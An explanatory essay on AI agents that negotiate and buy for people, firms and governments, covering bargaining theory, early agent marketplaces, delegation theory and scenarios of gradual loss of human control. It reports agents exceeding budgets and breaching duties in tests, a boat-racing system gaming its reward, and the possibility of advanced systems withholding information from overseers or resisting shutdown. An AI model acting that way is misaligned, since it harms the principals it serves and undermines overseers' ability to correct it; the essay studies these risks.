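# AI agents that negotiate and transact for people, firms and governments, and what becomes of human control

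## What it means to send an AI agent to make a deal

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as making an offer or a payment, rather than only giving advice. People, firms and governments have begun to use agents to search, haggle, buy and sell for them. This raises the questions of who gains or loses when agents make deals, and whether the people using them still control what they do. The sale of a second-hand bicycle can introduce the terms needed to discuss both questions.

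### The price of a bicycle

Suppose the seller would accept as little as $40 for the bicycle and the buyer would pay as much as $80. These figures are their *reservation prices*, the worst prices at which each would still prefer the deal to no deal. CORE Econ's *Glossary*, part of a free economics textbook, uses the term only for sellers and calls a buyer's limit "willingness to pay". *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, by Roth and Ockenfels, applies it to buyers too, which is more convenient when discussing bargaining.

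Any price between $40 and $80 leaves both people better off than no sale. The *surplus*, the total gain from the deal, is the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's, or $40. At a price p, the buyer gains 80 − p and the seller gains p − 40, which add up to 40. At $60 they each gain $20, while at $45 the buyer gains $35 and the seller $5. Haggling within this range only changes how they divide the surplus, but if they fail to agree, they lose all of it.

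Reservation prices depend on the *outside option*, which is what a party gets by walking away. If the buyer finds an equally good bicycle nearby for $55, she has no reason to pay more than $55 for this one. The surplus in this deal shrinks to $15, but she is better off because the seller can no longer hold out for $70. CORE Econ's *Changing the rules*, a section of an introductory textbook, shows the same effect with a polluting firm and its worker. When the worker's life elsewhere improves from 50 to 80 on a quality-of-life scale, the firm has to improve its offer from 51 to 81, and its profit falls from $169 million to $139 million. One cause it lists for this improvement is a better job-search tool on the worker's phone. An agent could therefore help its user just by finding better alternatives, without haggling.

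*Bargaining power* is a party's ability to get a larger share of the surplus. Its sources include outside options, patience, skill and knowledge of the other side's limit. Bargaining theory has formulas for some of these.

When each side of a sale uses an agent, the buyer and the seller are each a *principal*, the person, firm or government for whom an agent acts. For the buyer, the *counterparty* is the seller or the seller's agent. Her *mandate* is what she has told her agent to seek and what she permits it to do, in this case to find a bicycle for commuting, spend at most $80 and tell nobody that figure. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote such mandates for simulated shoppers. They told each buyer agent the product, its retail price and the budget. They instructed it to seek the lowest possible price, reject anything above the budget and, among other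 guidelines, not reveal the budget unless necessary.

A buyer's budget can exceed her reservation price, which is the most she would willingly pay for the item. Suppose she has $100 to spend and values the item at $80, but tells her agent only the budget. If the agent buys at $90, it has stayed within its mandate but left her $10 worse off than if she had bought nothing.

There is also the *provider*, the company that builds or runs the agent. If it takes a commission from sellers or owns the marketplace, it has its own interests in what the agent does.

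### From automatic bidding to language models

Software has bargained with people's money since the 1990s. eBay's *Automatic bidding* help page describes a system in which the user enters the highest price she would pay and the system raises her bid only as far as needed to keep her in the lead. If her limit is $80 and her rival's is $55, she pays $56. *The Timing of Bids in Internet Auctions* (Ockenfels and Roth, 2002) treated this as a simple software agent supplied by the auction house, and found that many people did not follow eBay's advice to bid once, early, at their true maximum. In the sample, 38 percent of bidders bid at least twice, and 14 percent placed their last bid in the final five minutes. Other companies sold "sniping" agents that bid seconds before the close, when rivals have no time to respond. eBay had a stake in how customers used its agent. Ockenfels and Roth noted that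 if sniping spread, eBay's auctions would gradually turn into sealed-bid auctions, which eBay and its sellers might not welcome if visible bids push prices up.

In *Kasbah*, Chavez and Maes described a more ambitious system in 1996, a web marketplace built at the MIT Media Lab where agents haggled for both sides. A seller entered a desired price, a lowest acceptable price, a deadline and one of three curves for lowering the asking price over time. Buyers' agents worked the same way in reverse. In their worked example, a seller's agent that started at 100, with a floor of 50, met a buyer's agent that started at 70, with a ceiling of 110. They closed at 79 after about a minute and a half, which gave the seller 29 of the surplus and the buyer 31. The agents used no AI techniques, and people who tried them out on playing cards were disappointed when an agent accepted the first adequate offer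 while a better one was available. Instead of choosing curves, they wanted to give broad directions, as a homeowner does to an estate agent, and leave the rest to the software.

*A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes the next trial. On 30 October 1996, 171 visitors to a symposium traded real objects for play money through 625 agents, 510 of which made deals. The researchers had simplified the agents because early user tests suggested that people felt uncomfortable handing a sale to an agent whose behaviour was complex and hard to predict. Together, the two papers suggest that users wanted to give loose instructions but still predict exactly what would happen.

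Language models let people give agents loose instructions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, attributes new forms of autonomy to the models' ability to process natural language. A person can therefore set a negotiating agent's mandate in conversation, the goods need not come from a fixed list, and agents can argue about an item's condition. Agents in the 1996 trial could send each other only two kinds of message, a request for a price and an offer. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial in which the AI company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees, the agents wrote listings, offers and counteroffers in ordinary English with no set protocol. One asked $75 for a ten-year-old folding bicycle. The buyer's agent brought up the tyres and a faulty latch and offered $55, and they settled on $65.

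Language model agents are less predictable than Kasbah agents. A Kasbah agent could not sell below its floor, because the floor was part of the formula that set its price. A language model receives its price limit as one instruction among several, and Zhu and colleagues observed buyer agents that completed purchases over budget. Results also vary with the model. When Anthropic ran parallel versions of its market, a stronger Claude model sold one person's broken folding bicycle for $65, while a weaker one sold it to the same buyer for $38. That is one hand-picked item, but it illustrates an *agent quality gap*, a difference in results that comes from one side having the more capable agent.

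### The stages of a delegated deal

An agent first needs an account of what its principal wants. The principal can decide almost everything at this stage, if she thinks of it. Anthropic's intake interviews took less than ten minutes, and nobody could correct an agent afterwards. One employee's agent judged his taste correctly but bought him a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned.

Then the agent searches. The bicycle buyer can say where to look and what to rule out, and she can ask for more candidates, but she cannot easily judge how good the bicycles it left out are. A shortlist of three looks the same whether the agent compared three hundred bicycles or stopped at the first page of results, and whether or not the provider earns a fee on one of the three.

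While the agents exchange offers, the principal can still change the limits if the system lets her. Visitors to the 1996 trial modified or deleted agents an average of 6.5 times each, in effect haggling by hand through the software. But some moves can't be undone. Once the buyer's agent has revealed that she would pay $80, the seller will still know that figure whatever she tells her agent later.

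Commitment matters most, because after it the buyer can no longer drop the bicycle without the seller's agreement or the law's help. The original Kasbah let users require their own approval before a deal became final. This is an *approval step*, a point at which the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. The trial version had no such step, so an offer bound both sides as soon as the other agent accepted it, and the owners found out afterwards by pager. On eBay the user commits even earlier, when she enters her maximum, because the bid itself is a contractual obligation. Anthropic's agents also closed deals without sign-off, though the company added that this does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world.

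A principal can set spending limits on the account or card used for payment, as well as on the agent. Some participants in the 1996 trial bought more than they could pay for, which Chavez and colleagues traced to a mismatch between the money an owner had and the sums her agents could offer. Someone who sends out three agents to buy one bicycle, each with an $80 limit, may end up owing $240 for three bicycles. The researchers suggested a cap on total spending across an owner's agents, or linked agents that stop once one succeeds.

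The last step is putting mistakes right. If the frame turns out to be cracked, or the agent has bought a child's bicycle, the buyer can decide whether to complain and to whom, but her chances depend on arrangements somebody made beforehand. In a 1996 trial, a transaction centre stepped in with spare cash and goods whenever one party failed to appear. For a longer trial without that backup, the researchers planned a system for reporting people who backed out of their agents' deals. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". This seems too strong if it means that no law applies, since eBay already treats a bid placed through its automatic system as a contract. It is harder to say how existing rules divide the loss when an agent errs.

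### What human control consists of

*Human control* over a delegated deal is the principal's ability to set the aim, see what the agent does, stop or change it before it binds her, and obtain a remedy afterwards. A system can offer some of these without the others. Kasbah's first design gave users adjustable limits, a record of every conversation and the option of final approval, but its designers had not yet worked out what should happen when a trade went wrong. The trial version kept the adjustable limits, gave users a list of their active agents and completed deals, and removed the option of final approval. In Project Deal, people set the aim at the start and could watch two of the four parallel markets without knowing which one was real, but they could not stop anything their agents did.

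*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator and consultant to approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs consent, and the approver may set the conditions for asking in advance. An observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. An off switch may give the user quite a lot of control over a warehouse robot, but it is of little use in a purchase once the seller has accepted and the buyer is committed. The paper also raises as an open problem that users may disengage and give "meaningless approvals". A buyer who taps "yes" to every request is not using her power to stop a deal.

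Whether people control an agent is separate from whether it gets a good price, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. An agent that nobody supervises may get the bicycle for $45, while a buyer who approves every message may pay $79.

The four abilities also help to separate an agent that advises from one that acts. If software only suggests offering $55, the buyer can ignore it, but if it sends the offer itself, it changes her position before she has seen the offer. Disclosing her limit also changes her position, so an agent can act for her without signing anything. The distinction is less clear in practice, because someone who copies out every suggestion without reading it has effectively delegated the decision, though she could start reading again at any moment.

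### Individuals, firms and governments as principals

When an individual sends an agent to buy a bicycle, the same person usually sets the mandate, pays and uses the bicycle. If she overpays, she bears the loss, and she may reasonably decide that avoiding an evening of haggling was worth $10. But she has little time to watch the agent and probably no way to test it.

When a courier firm uses an agent to buy 200 bicycles, control is spread over many people. A purchasing manager writes the mandate, the finance department sees the payments, somebody in IT can switch the agent off, and lawyers pursue the supplier. The riders have to use whatever bicycles the agent buys. Firms have long used signing limits and audits when delegating to employees, and they can apply the same tools to software. But a firm can formally have all four abilities while no single employee knows what the agent agreed to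 or why. The person who writes the mandate may also have aims that differ from the firm's, such as meeting a quarterly target.

A city that negotiates a contract for a public bicycle scheme spends its citizens' money, and the officials who write the agent's mandate answer to those citizens. Citizens cannot approve each offer, and the city cannot publish its reservation price during the talks because the bidders would see it too. Most of the public's control therefore comes later, through auditors, courts, elected representatives and voters, who all need a record of what the agent conceded and on whose instructions. A government may also send an agent to negotiate with a citizen over a fine or a benefit claim. The citizen is then both the counterparty and one of the people the government must answer to. Her outside option is usually poor, because she cannot, for example, take a tax dispute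 to a different tax office.

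## Scenarios for individuals, firms and governments

The money the bicycle buyer saves by haggling may not be worth an evening of her time, but an agent could haggle for her without taking up that time. Most published scenarios for negotiation by agents start from this difference, then disagree about who gains and whether people still control the outcome. These scenarios are arguments about the future, so they are only as good as their proposed steps and the assumptions behind them.

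### When haggling costs almost nothing

Economists use the term *transaction costs* for the effort of finding a counterparty, agreeing terms and making sure both sides keep to them. In 1937 Ronald Coase used these costs to explain why firms exist. A courier company, for example, employs a mechanic because hiring one for every puncture would take too much arranging. People do much of this work. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do it very cheaply, and that markets and the boundaries of firms would then shift.

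Agents are expected first to help people with single tasks, such as comparing prices, and then to take over whole tasks while people move to judgement and oversight. Eventually, firms would drop or redefine the old tasks and arrange the work around what agents do well. New markets could begin at that stage.

Cheaper haggling also leads people to bargain where they previously would not have. Suppose a buyer could talk a $30 lamp down by $5, but doing so would take half an hour that she values at $10. She pays the asking price. If an agent can do the haggling for 20 cents, she uses one, and so does everyone else. But once everyone haggles, the seller may raise the asking price to $35, and each buyer would then pay $30 for the lamp plus 20 cents for the agent. Agents can also start negotiating earlier and keep more negotiations going at once. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of opening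 talks in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027.

Lower costs can therefore make a market more efficient without determining who keeps the savings, as Shahidi and colleagues accept. They think consumers would gain most clearly where firms now profit from consumers' mistakes, such as choosing phone contracts that don't match their usage. An agent could also ask questions that the person it represents avoids. A job applicant may not want to raise maternity leave with an employer, but if both sides commit their agents to ask every lawful question, asking about it reveals nothing about her. But a seller who learns a buyer's preferences through the buyer's agent can set a price just for that buyer, and firms may make prices harder to compare once agents start comparing them. Many economists predicted that the internet would eliminate price differences by making search easier, but it largely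 didn't.

The scenario also depends on agents knowing what people want. Selling a house is fairly easy to delegate, because the seller mostly trades price against speed. A buyer cares about schools, light, commuting time and dozens of other things, some of which she has never put into words. Her agent can fail because she left something out or because it misread what she said. Shahidi and colleagues hope that agents will also help identify preferences, for instance by noticing that a buyer keeps choosing houses near parks. They expect people to adopt agents more readily where preferences are simple, which suggests that house sellers may get useful agents before buyers do.

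In workshop slides also called *The Coasean Singularity?*, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) add a more basic assumption, that people will keep using markets to satisfy their wants as efficiently as they can. They also give a counterexample, Kurt Vonnegut's essay on buying envelopes, in which the pleasure comes from the errand itself.

### Open dealing or closed platforms

An agent can search widely only if other agents will deal with it. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) describes *assistant agents* that act for consumers and *service agents* that act for businesses. Its scenario requires both kinds to spread and to communicate directly. An assistant agent that clicks through websites as a person would can do little with a caterer whose site has only a basic contact form, but it could work out the menu with the caterer's service agent.

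Direct communication between assistants and sellers would remove one reason for going through Amazon or Expedia, which charge fees for standardising how buyers and sellers find each other. If an assistant can reach every hotel, a traveller can book without the platform and still have the same choice of hotels. Platforms also vet sellers and settle disputes, so Rothschild and colleagues expect them to keep a role, perhaps with lower profits because switching is easy.

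Whether this happens depends as much on which agents are allowed to deal with each other as on technology. Rothschild and colleagues describe two possibilities. In a *web of agents*, any agent can join and deal with any other, much as any browser can open any website. In an *agentic walled garden*, a large provider gives people a free assistant and decides which service agents it may contact. In March 2025, for example, Meta began offering businesses free service agents that only users of its own platforms could reach. The owner of a walled garden can screen out frauds and insure users against an agent's mistakes, but it can also charge for access, as app stores do. Rothschild and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, do not predict which will prevail, but they name the company's Copilot among the assistants well placed to become gatekeepers.

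Open agent networks need someone to pay for their upkeep. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) attributes the failure of the Semantic Web, an earlier plan for a web that software could interpret, to the lack of revenue for maintaining its shared vocabularies. It argues that agent networks with no way to pay contributors are likely to stay closed or collapse. Payment companies have begun to address this problem. In September 2025, Stripe and OpenAI announced an open specification for agent purchases. Closed platforms are therefore not inevitable, though they start with the users and the income.

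It also matters whose agent the buyer uses. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent she brings herself from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which she borrows from the platform like shoes at a bowling alley. The borrowed agent may work better on that site, but the platform can make it steer her towards whatever earns the platform most. An agent provider that sells rankings to advertisers could do the same with an agent she thinks of as her own.

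### Markets that grow and markets that somebody designs

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked markets where agents trade with one another. Such an economy can emerge by accident or be designed. Its boundary with the human economy can be permeable or impermeable, depending on how easily events on one side affect the other. The 1996 Kasbah trial was a designed market with a partly permeable boundary, because people traded real belongings for play money. If agents start spending dollars in ordinary shops, the market is accidental and its boundary is almost completely permeable.

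Tomašev and colleagues assume the world is heading for the accidental, permeable kind of agent economy. Nobody needs to choose it, because each person gains by letting her agent deal with existing shops, and one shop that refuses agents does not close off the rest. They worry about speed. The usual explanation for the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse, is that automated trading programs reacted to one another too fast for people to intervene, and a failure among purchasing agents could spread in the same way. They also foresee *high-frequency negotiation*, in which users keep demanding agents that bargain more often. An advantage of 50 cents hardly matters on one bicycle but adds up to $5,000 over ten thousand small deals. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) is more cautious about the near term, and predicts that agents will use and provide services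 under explicit governance before machines trade with one another fully autonomously.

To counter unequal bargaining power, Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work. Each user gets the same amount of a special currency, and her agent bids with it for shared resources such as computing power or access to data. The result is fair if it passes Dworkin's *envy test*, which requires that nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover currency than her own.

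Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each and are bidding for two holiday rooms. Ana values the beach room at 70 credits and the city room at 40, while Ben values them at 60 and 55. If the beach room costs 20 credits and the city room is free, Ana takes the beach room and Ben takes the city room. Ana values her room and remaining credits at 150 in total, and would value Ben's at 140. Ben values his own at 155 and would value Ana's at 140, so neither envies the other.

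If Ben instead had a weaker agent that wrongly believed he valued the beach room at 90, it would outbid Ana at 31 credits, because at that price she would rather have the free city room. Ben would end up with a room and credits worth 129 to him, instead of the 155 he would have had with the city room. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets do not make the agents equally skilled. Their auction also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one in the market. And if people could freely buy credits with dollars, the rich would start with more, so the currency needs a guarded boundary. Tomašev and colleagues do not expect such a boundary to appear by itself.

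Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call the outcome a design choice. A government or a group of large platforms may be able to make that choice, but a person who needs a room in August hardly can.

### Better agents, and more of them

People with more money can send better agents to the same market. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into three parts: whether someone can use an agent at all (availability), how good the agent is (quality), and how many they can run (quantity).

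Having more agents can be an advantage in negotiation. A landlord with 500 agents could negotiate with every applicant in a city at once and learn from each refusal, while a tenant with one agent could learn only from her own case. Sharp and colleagues compare using many agents to directing a workforce. They argue that this distinguishes agents from earlier tools, which made a person better at a task but still needed her to do it. They add that near-identical agents soon duplicate one another's work, so 500 may be little better than 50.

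Early evidence on agent quality supports their concern. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites several works, including the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, for the claim that weaker agents predictably lose to stronger ones. The proposed remedies it lists are a baseline service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar capability. Matching agents by capability could work for people trading bicycles, but a tenant who wants a particular flat has to deal with whatever agent the landlord uses.

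This inequality will last only if the quality gap between agents does. Few organizations can afford to train the most powerful models, and providers charge more for stronger reasoning. But Sharp and colleagues accept that the gains from better agents may taper off, leaving a cheap agent good enough for most uses. This seems likely when agents haggle over a single price. In the bicycle sale, even a perfect agent cannot win more than the $40 surplus. A better agent has far more room to gain an advantage in a contract with hundreds of terms.

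Agents should be compared with bargaining today, where an insurer has lawyers and price analysts and its customer usually has no help. Even a mediocre agent could narrow that gap, though the insurer's agent might still be better. Sharp and colleagues therefore also treat agents as a possible equaliser, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* makes a similar point about the power platforms now hold over their users. However, people with few alternatives would probably depend most on their agents, and so would suffer most from a bad agent or an interrupted service. They might also find it hard to complain, because the harm can build up over many slightly worse deals without any single clear wrong.

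### Control lost through sensible delegations

People can lose control even when their AI agents get them good prices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control gradually, without any AI system seizing power or even disobeying.

Competition pushes firms to hand control to agents. Imagine two courier firms that both buy through agents. One keeps an approval step that delays each order by a day, while the other removes it and gets better prices. The first firm's manager then removes hers too, and her figures support the decision. Since agents now do the buying, neither firm trains anyone to do it. A few years later, the suppliers also use agents, the contracts have grown too long for people to read, and nobody at either firm could take over the buying again. Kulveit and colleagues describe these pressures in general terms: firms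 that keep strict human oversight fall behind, employers stop investing in skills they expect to automate, and the work becomes too fast and complex to supervise.

They then extend the argument to whole societies. People influence an economy through deliberate acts such as boycotts, but also because it depends on their labour and spending. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI replaces their labour, people lose their wages and much of that influence. A state that can tax AI profits also depends less on its citizens, like a government that lives on oil revenue. Public payments would help people without wages but make them dependent on that same state. Growth might look excellent throughout, which would make the loss of influence harder to notice. All this would happen only if AI replaced most human work, which purchasing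 agents alone would not do.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply, objects that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what people want. It argues that people are often selfish or incompetent, and that such a system might increase their effective control. The objection is strong for one buyer with one faithful agent. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, because in their scenario every agent can follow the instructions it was given while the system drifts away from human interests.

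Another question in the reply is why societies could not deal with the problems as they emerge. That depends on whether people can still act once the problems are clear. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which people delegate to AI because they are less efficient than it is, lose their abilities through disuse and find it harder and harder to resist. The essay also casts doubt on a premise of the original argument, that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes.

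Jedlička (2026), a critic of technological determinism, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios count only the feedback that speeds the process up and leave out the resistance it would provoke, from organised opposition to social conflict. This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people would not coordinate and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. But they give little reason to think the companies would win every time. A commenter on LessWrong's *gradual disempowerment* page wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. Kulveit and colleagues' paper does propose things to measure, including how much AI systems spend without supervision.

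### Governments as buyers, negotiators and decision-makers

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to delegate to AI for much the same reasons as firms: officials have limited time, and rival states will use AI if they don't. Purchasing is the government work most similar to what firms do. A city's agent could read every bid for its public bicycle scheme, question bidders about repair times and negotiate with all of them at once. Shahidi and colleagues list procurement between businesses among the markets likely to adopt agents early, because comparing offers takes so much work.

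How much the city gains depends on how well the mandate captures its aims. Price and fleet size are easy to state, but fair service for poorer districts is harder. Bidders also have a strong incentive to learn how the agent scores bids and to write theirs accordingly. A multinational supplier can probably afford better agents than a small town can, so the public may have the weaker agent.

In talks between states, agents might only help prepare, by predicting the other side's concessions or searching for packages that both would accept, while ministers still make every offer. But if one delegation's agents produced forty draft packages overnight, the other would need agents to read them by morning, so neither side could easily avoid using agents. States could go further and let agents exchange offers within limits that ministers set, and have people sign the result. Ratification would then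 serve as an approval step, but a parliament that can only accept or reject a long treaty has less control over its terms than a minister who chose each concession.

Sharp and colleagues raise the possibility that governments will allow only weakened versions of their best agents to be exported. A small country could then be negotiating a trade deal with the country that supplies its agent, and that country would know exactly what the agent cannot do.

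Citizens' agents would put pressure on the state. Forms and procedures are hardest on people with low incomes, and Sharp and colleagues suggest that agents built for the public good could fill in the forms and pursue entitlements for them. But if everyone uses such agents, offices can fall behind. Suppose an office receives 80 appeals a day and can decide 100. If agents make appealing effortless and the number doubles to 160, the backlog grows by 60 a day and reaches 1,200 after twenty working days. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same congestion in hiring, where AI makes customised applications easy to produce and employers struggle to pick out good candidates. Even if every appeal is justified, each one adds to the wait for others, and the delay is hardest on claimants who need the money for rent.

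The office has few good options. It could charge a fee for each filing, much as Shahidi and colleagues imagine platforms charging for posts. That would reduce the number of filings, but it would also deter the people the benefit is meant for. A limit on filings per person would be fairer, but the office would need a reliable way to check identity. The office could also let its own agents decide claims, which might clear the backlog but leave no official who knows the case when a claimant asks for reasons. If offices redesign their services around agents, citizens without one could fare worst.

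### Assumptions behind the scenarios

The scenarios turn on five assumptions, any of which might hold for a bicycle and fail for a treaty.

| Assumption | Where it matters most | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agents learn what people want | Reorganised markets (Shahidi and colleagues); fair auctions (Tomašev and colleagues) | Agents close deals quickly that their principals would have refused |
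| Quality gaps persist | Unequal results (Sharp and colleagues) | Cheap agents bargain about as well as expensive ones, and outside options matter more |
| The losing side does not notice | Lasting inequality (Sharp and colleagues); gradual loss of control (Kulveit and colleagues) | Losers change agents, complain or organise, as Jedlička expects |
| People hand over more as agents improve | Substitution for human work (Shahidi and colleagues); gradual loss of control (Kulveit and colleagues) | People keep approval steps for important deals and give up some speed |
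| Providers stay loyal to users | Consumer gains from open dealing (Rothschild and colleagues) | Cheap search leads buyers to whichever seller pays the provider |

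## Delegation theory: why an agent may not do what its principal wants

People delegate because somebody else has more time, skill or information than they do. For the same reasons, they find it hard to check the work, and the person they chose may have different aims. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem* and developed the theory for managers, brokers and employees. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the theory to AI systems, along with the law of agency, which covers the duties people owe to those they act for.

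### Hidden information and hidden action

Before hiring an agent, a principal usually knows less about the agent's ability than the agent does, which is called *hidden information*. Afterwards, the principal may be unable to tell whether the agent did the work properly, which is called *hidden action*. Hidden action tempts the agent to cut corners, and this temptation is called *moral hazard*.

Suppose a buyer pays a human shopper to find her a bicycle. A careful search costs him $6 in effort and has an 80 percent chance of finding a bargain that saves her $20. A lazy search costs him nothing and has a 30 percent chance. If she could watch him, she would pay him $6 to search carefully and keep $10 of the expected $16 saving. But she only sees the bicycle, and even a careful search might not find a bargain. With a flat fee, he has no reason to make the effort. She could offer a bonus for a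 bargain, but since searching carefully raises his chance of earning it by 50 percentage points, the bonus has to be at least $12 to cover his $6. She then expects to pay $9.60 and keep $6.40, only 40 cents more than a lazy search would have saved her.

In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström worked out when extra information improves such a contract. Even an imperfect signal helps if it reveals something about the agent's effort that the result alone does not. A dated receipt from a shop across town might be such a signal.

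The principal can also sell the project to the agent, as *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains. The shopper would pay the buyer a fixed sum and keep whatever he saves, so he would search exactly as hard as the savings justify. This works only if he has the money and doesn't mind the risk. Otherwise the principal usually has to give up some of the total gain, some of her own share, or both.

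### Gaps in the mandate

A perfect contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Economists call this a *complete contingent contract*, and hardly anyone can write one. People don't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and a court may not be able to verify what happened. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably didn't mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

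The bicycle buyer's mandate has the same problem. She set an $80 limit but did not mention stolen bicycles, or what to do if a much better bicycle costs $82.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers face this problem when they write a *reward function*, the rule that scores a system's behaviour in training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets collecting points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them.

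Better measurement of one goal can make things worse. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary repairs. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests don't capture. A bicycle's price is easier to score than the state of its brakes, so a developer who trains buying agents to get low prices may produce agents that buy bad bicycles. In such cases, economists sometimes advise weakening the reward for the measurable task, even though a stronger one is available.

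Human agents fill many gaps in their contracts without instructions. Someone hired to carry boxes walks around a vase in his way, although his contract doesn't mention vases, because he knows that if he broke it he might have to pay for it, lose his job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need some way to consult the laws and customs that guide people, because a fixed list of values would be as incomplete as the contract. Their paper predates today's language models, which can probably infer that a commuter doesn't want a stolen bicycle, though it is harder for them to infer whether a particular commuter would pay $82.

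The agent could ask its principal. Kolt notes that the law sometimes expects human agents to ask, and otherwise to interpret their instructions reasonably. But every question takes up the principal's time, and if she has to answer them all, she gains little by delegating.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

When a mandate doesn't cover a decision, someone still has to make it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the ability to get one's preferred choice implemented. Real authority depends on who has the information.

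A buyer whose agent needs her approval for every purchase has full formal authority. Suppose 70 percent of the bicycles it proposes are worth $20 more to her than they cost, the other 30 percent are worth $10 less, and she can't tell which is which from the listing. She gains an average of $11 per bicycle by approving every proposal and nothing by rejecting them all, so she approves them all and her veto makes no difference to what she buys.

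Inspecting each bicycle would let her reject the bad ones and raise her average gain to $14, but it is worth doing only if an inspection costs her less than $3. If it takes half an hour that she values at $10, she does better to approve without looking. People who click "yes" to every request may therefore be acting reasonably.

Even a principal who inspects carefully sees only what the agent shows her, so a veto protects her from bad deals she can recognise but doesn't help her find the best deal.

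Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgent decisions among the things that shift real authority to subordinates. Both are likely with AI agents. For example, a purchasing manager who spends three minutes on each of 200 daily requests would need ten hours to get through them.

In their theory, giving the agent more real authority also encourages initiative. An employee who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to research suppliers. The boss may therefore do better by staying uninformed, since this makes her promise not to interfere believable. This reason for staying uninformed seems weaker when the agent is a language model, which is unlikely to search less carefully just because its user rejected yesterday's suggestion. However, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a related problem could arise with more advanced systems, which might have an incentive to withhold information from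 a person who could use it to switch them off.

They also suggest that an agent's willingness to ask for approval might be a sign that its aims are close to its principal's, because an agent with more distant aims loses more when its principal overrules it. But they point out that an agent could ask often about choices where it already agrees with its principal and stay quiet about the rest. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how much control the principal has.

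### When the agent is software

Most remedies for moral hazard work through the agent's self-interest. A human shopper may respond to a bonus, a fine or the threat of dismissal, but an AI agent earns no wage and has no career to lose. Kolt argues that building such motives into AI agents could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a new conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, which a bonus won't fix. For example, a customer-service agent may misstate a company's policy because it has never met a similar case.

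Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a theory about conflicting interests can apply even to a system that has no interests of its own. The human shopper cut corners because a careful search cost him $6, which software doesn't have to bear. They accept that an AI agent and its designer share a goal in principle, but the system acts on the goal it was given, which may differ from the one people meant. That is how the boat-racing system's behaviour conflicted with its designers' aims. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call systems like this *weakly strategic*, and reserve *strongly strategic* for ones that might manipulate people or rewrite their own rewards.

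The reply is convincing about the diagnosis. If a developer rewards a buying agent for completed purchases, the agent may buy the bicycle for $79 when it could have paid $60 by waiting a day, whether or not we say that it has an interest in completing the purchase. But the objection is right about the remedies. Someone has to change the agent's training, instructions or tools, and the user can usually change only the instructions.

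One advantage of software over a human agent is that people can test it before they use it, far more extensively than an employer could test a job applicant. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu 2026) turned five legal duties of agents into automatic checks on negotiation records. The duties include never accepting terms worse than the principal's limit, asking before exceeding the agent's authority and keeping secrets. The study tested seventeen openly available models on 1,435 scenarios each, such as refund disputes and private sales, with a simulated principal who could grant or refuse consent. Of the deals the models made, 48 percent breached at least one duty, with individual models ranging from 18 to 96 percent. The models that closed more deals also tended to be more faithful, but a model's success at closing deals is little evidence that any particular deal is sound.

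These rates don't measure how often agents fail real customers. The counterparty followed a script that exploited any limit the agent disclosed, which Liu describes as deliberately harsher than today's language models. The models also ran with extended reasoning switched off or set low. But the results show that a buyer could learn a lot about an agent in advance, if somebody runs the tests and the provider doesn't change the model afterwards.

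The other advantage is that software can record everything it does. If the bicycle buyer had a full record of the human shopper's search, she could pay him $6 for searching carefully and keep the $10. With an AI agent, she could use the record to switch to another agent or support a complaint. However, she has to get the record from whoever holds it, which will often be the provider, and understand it. Kolt expects AI agents to act too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Other AI systems could monitor the agents, but they may have the same weaknesses.

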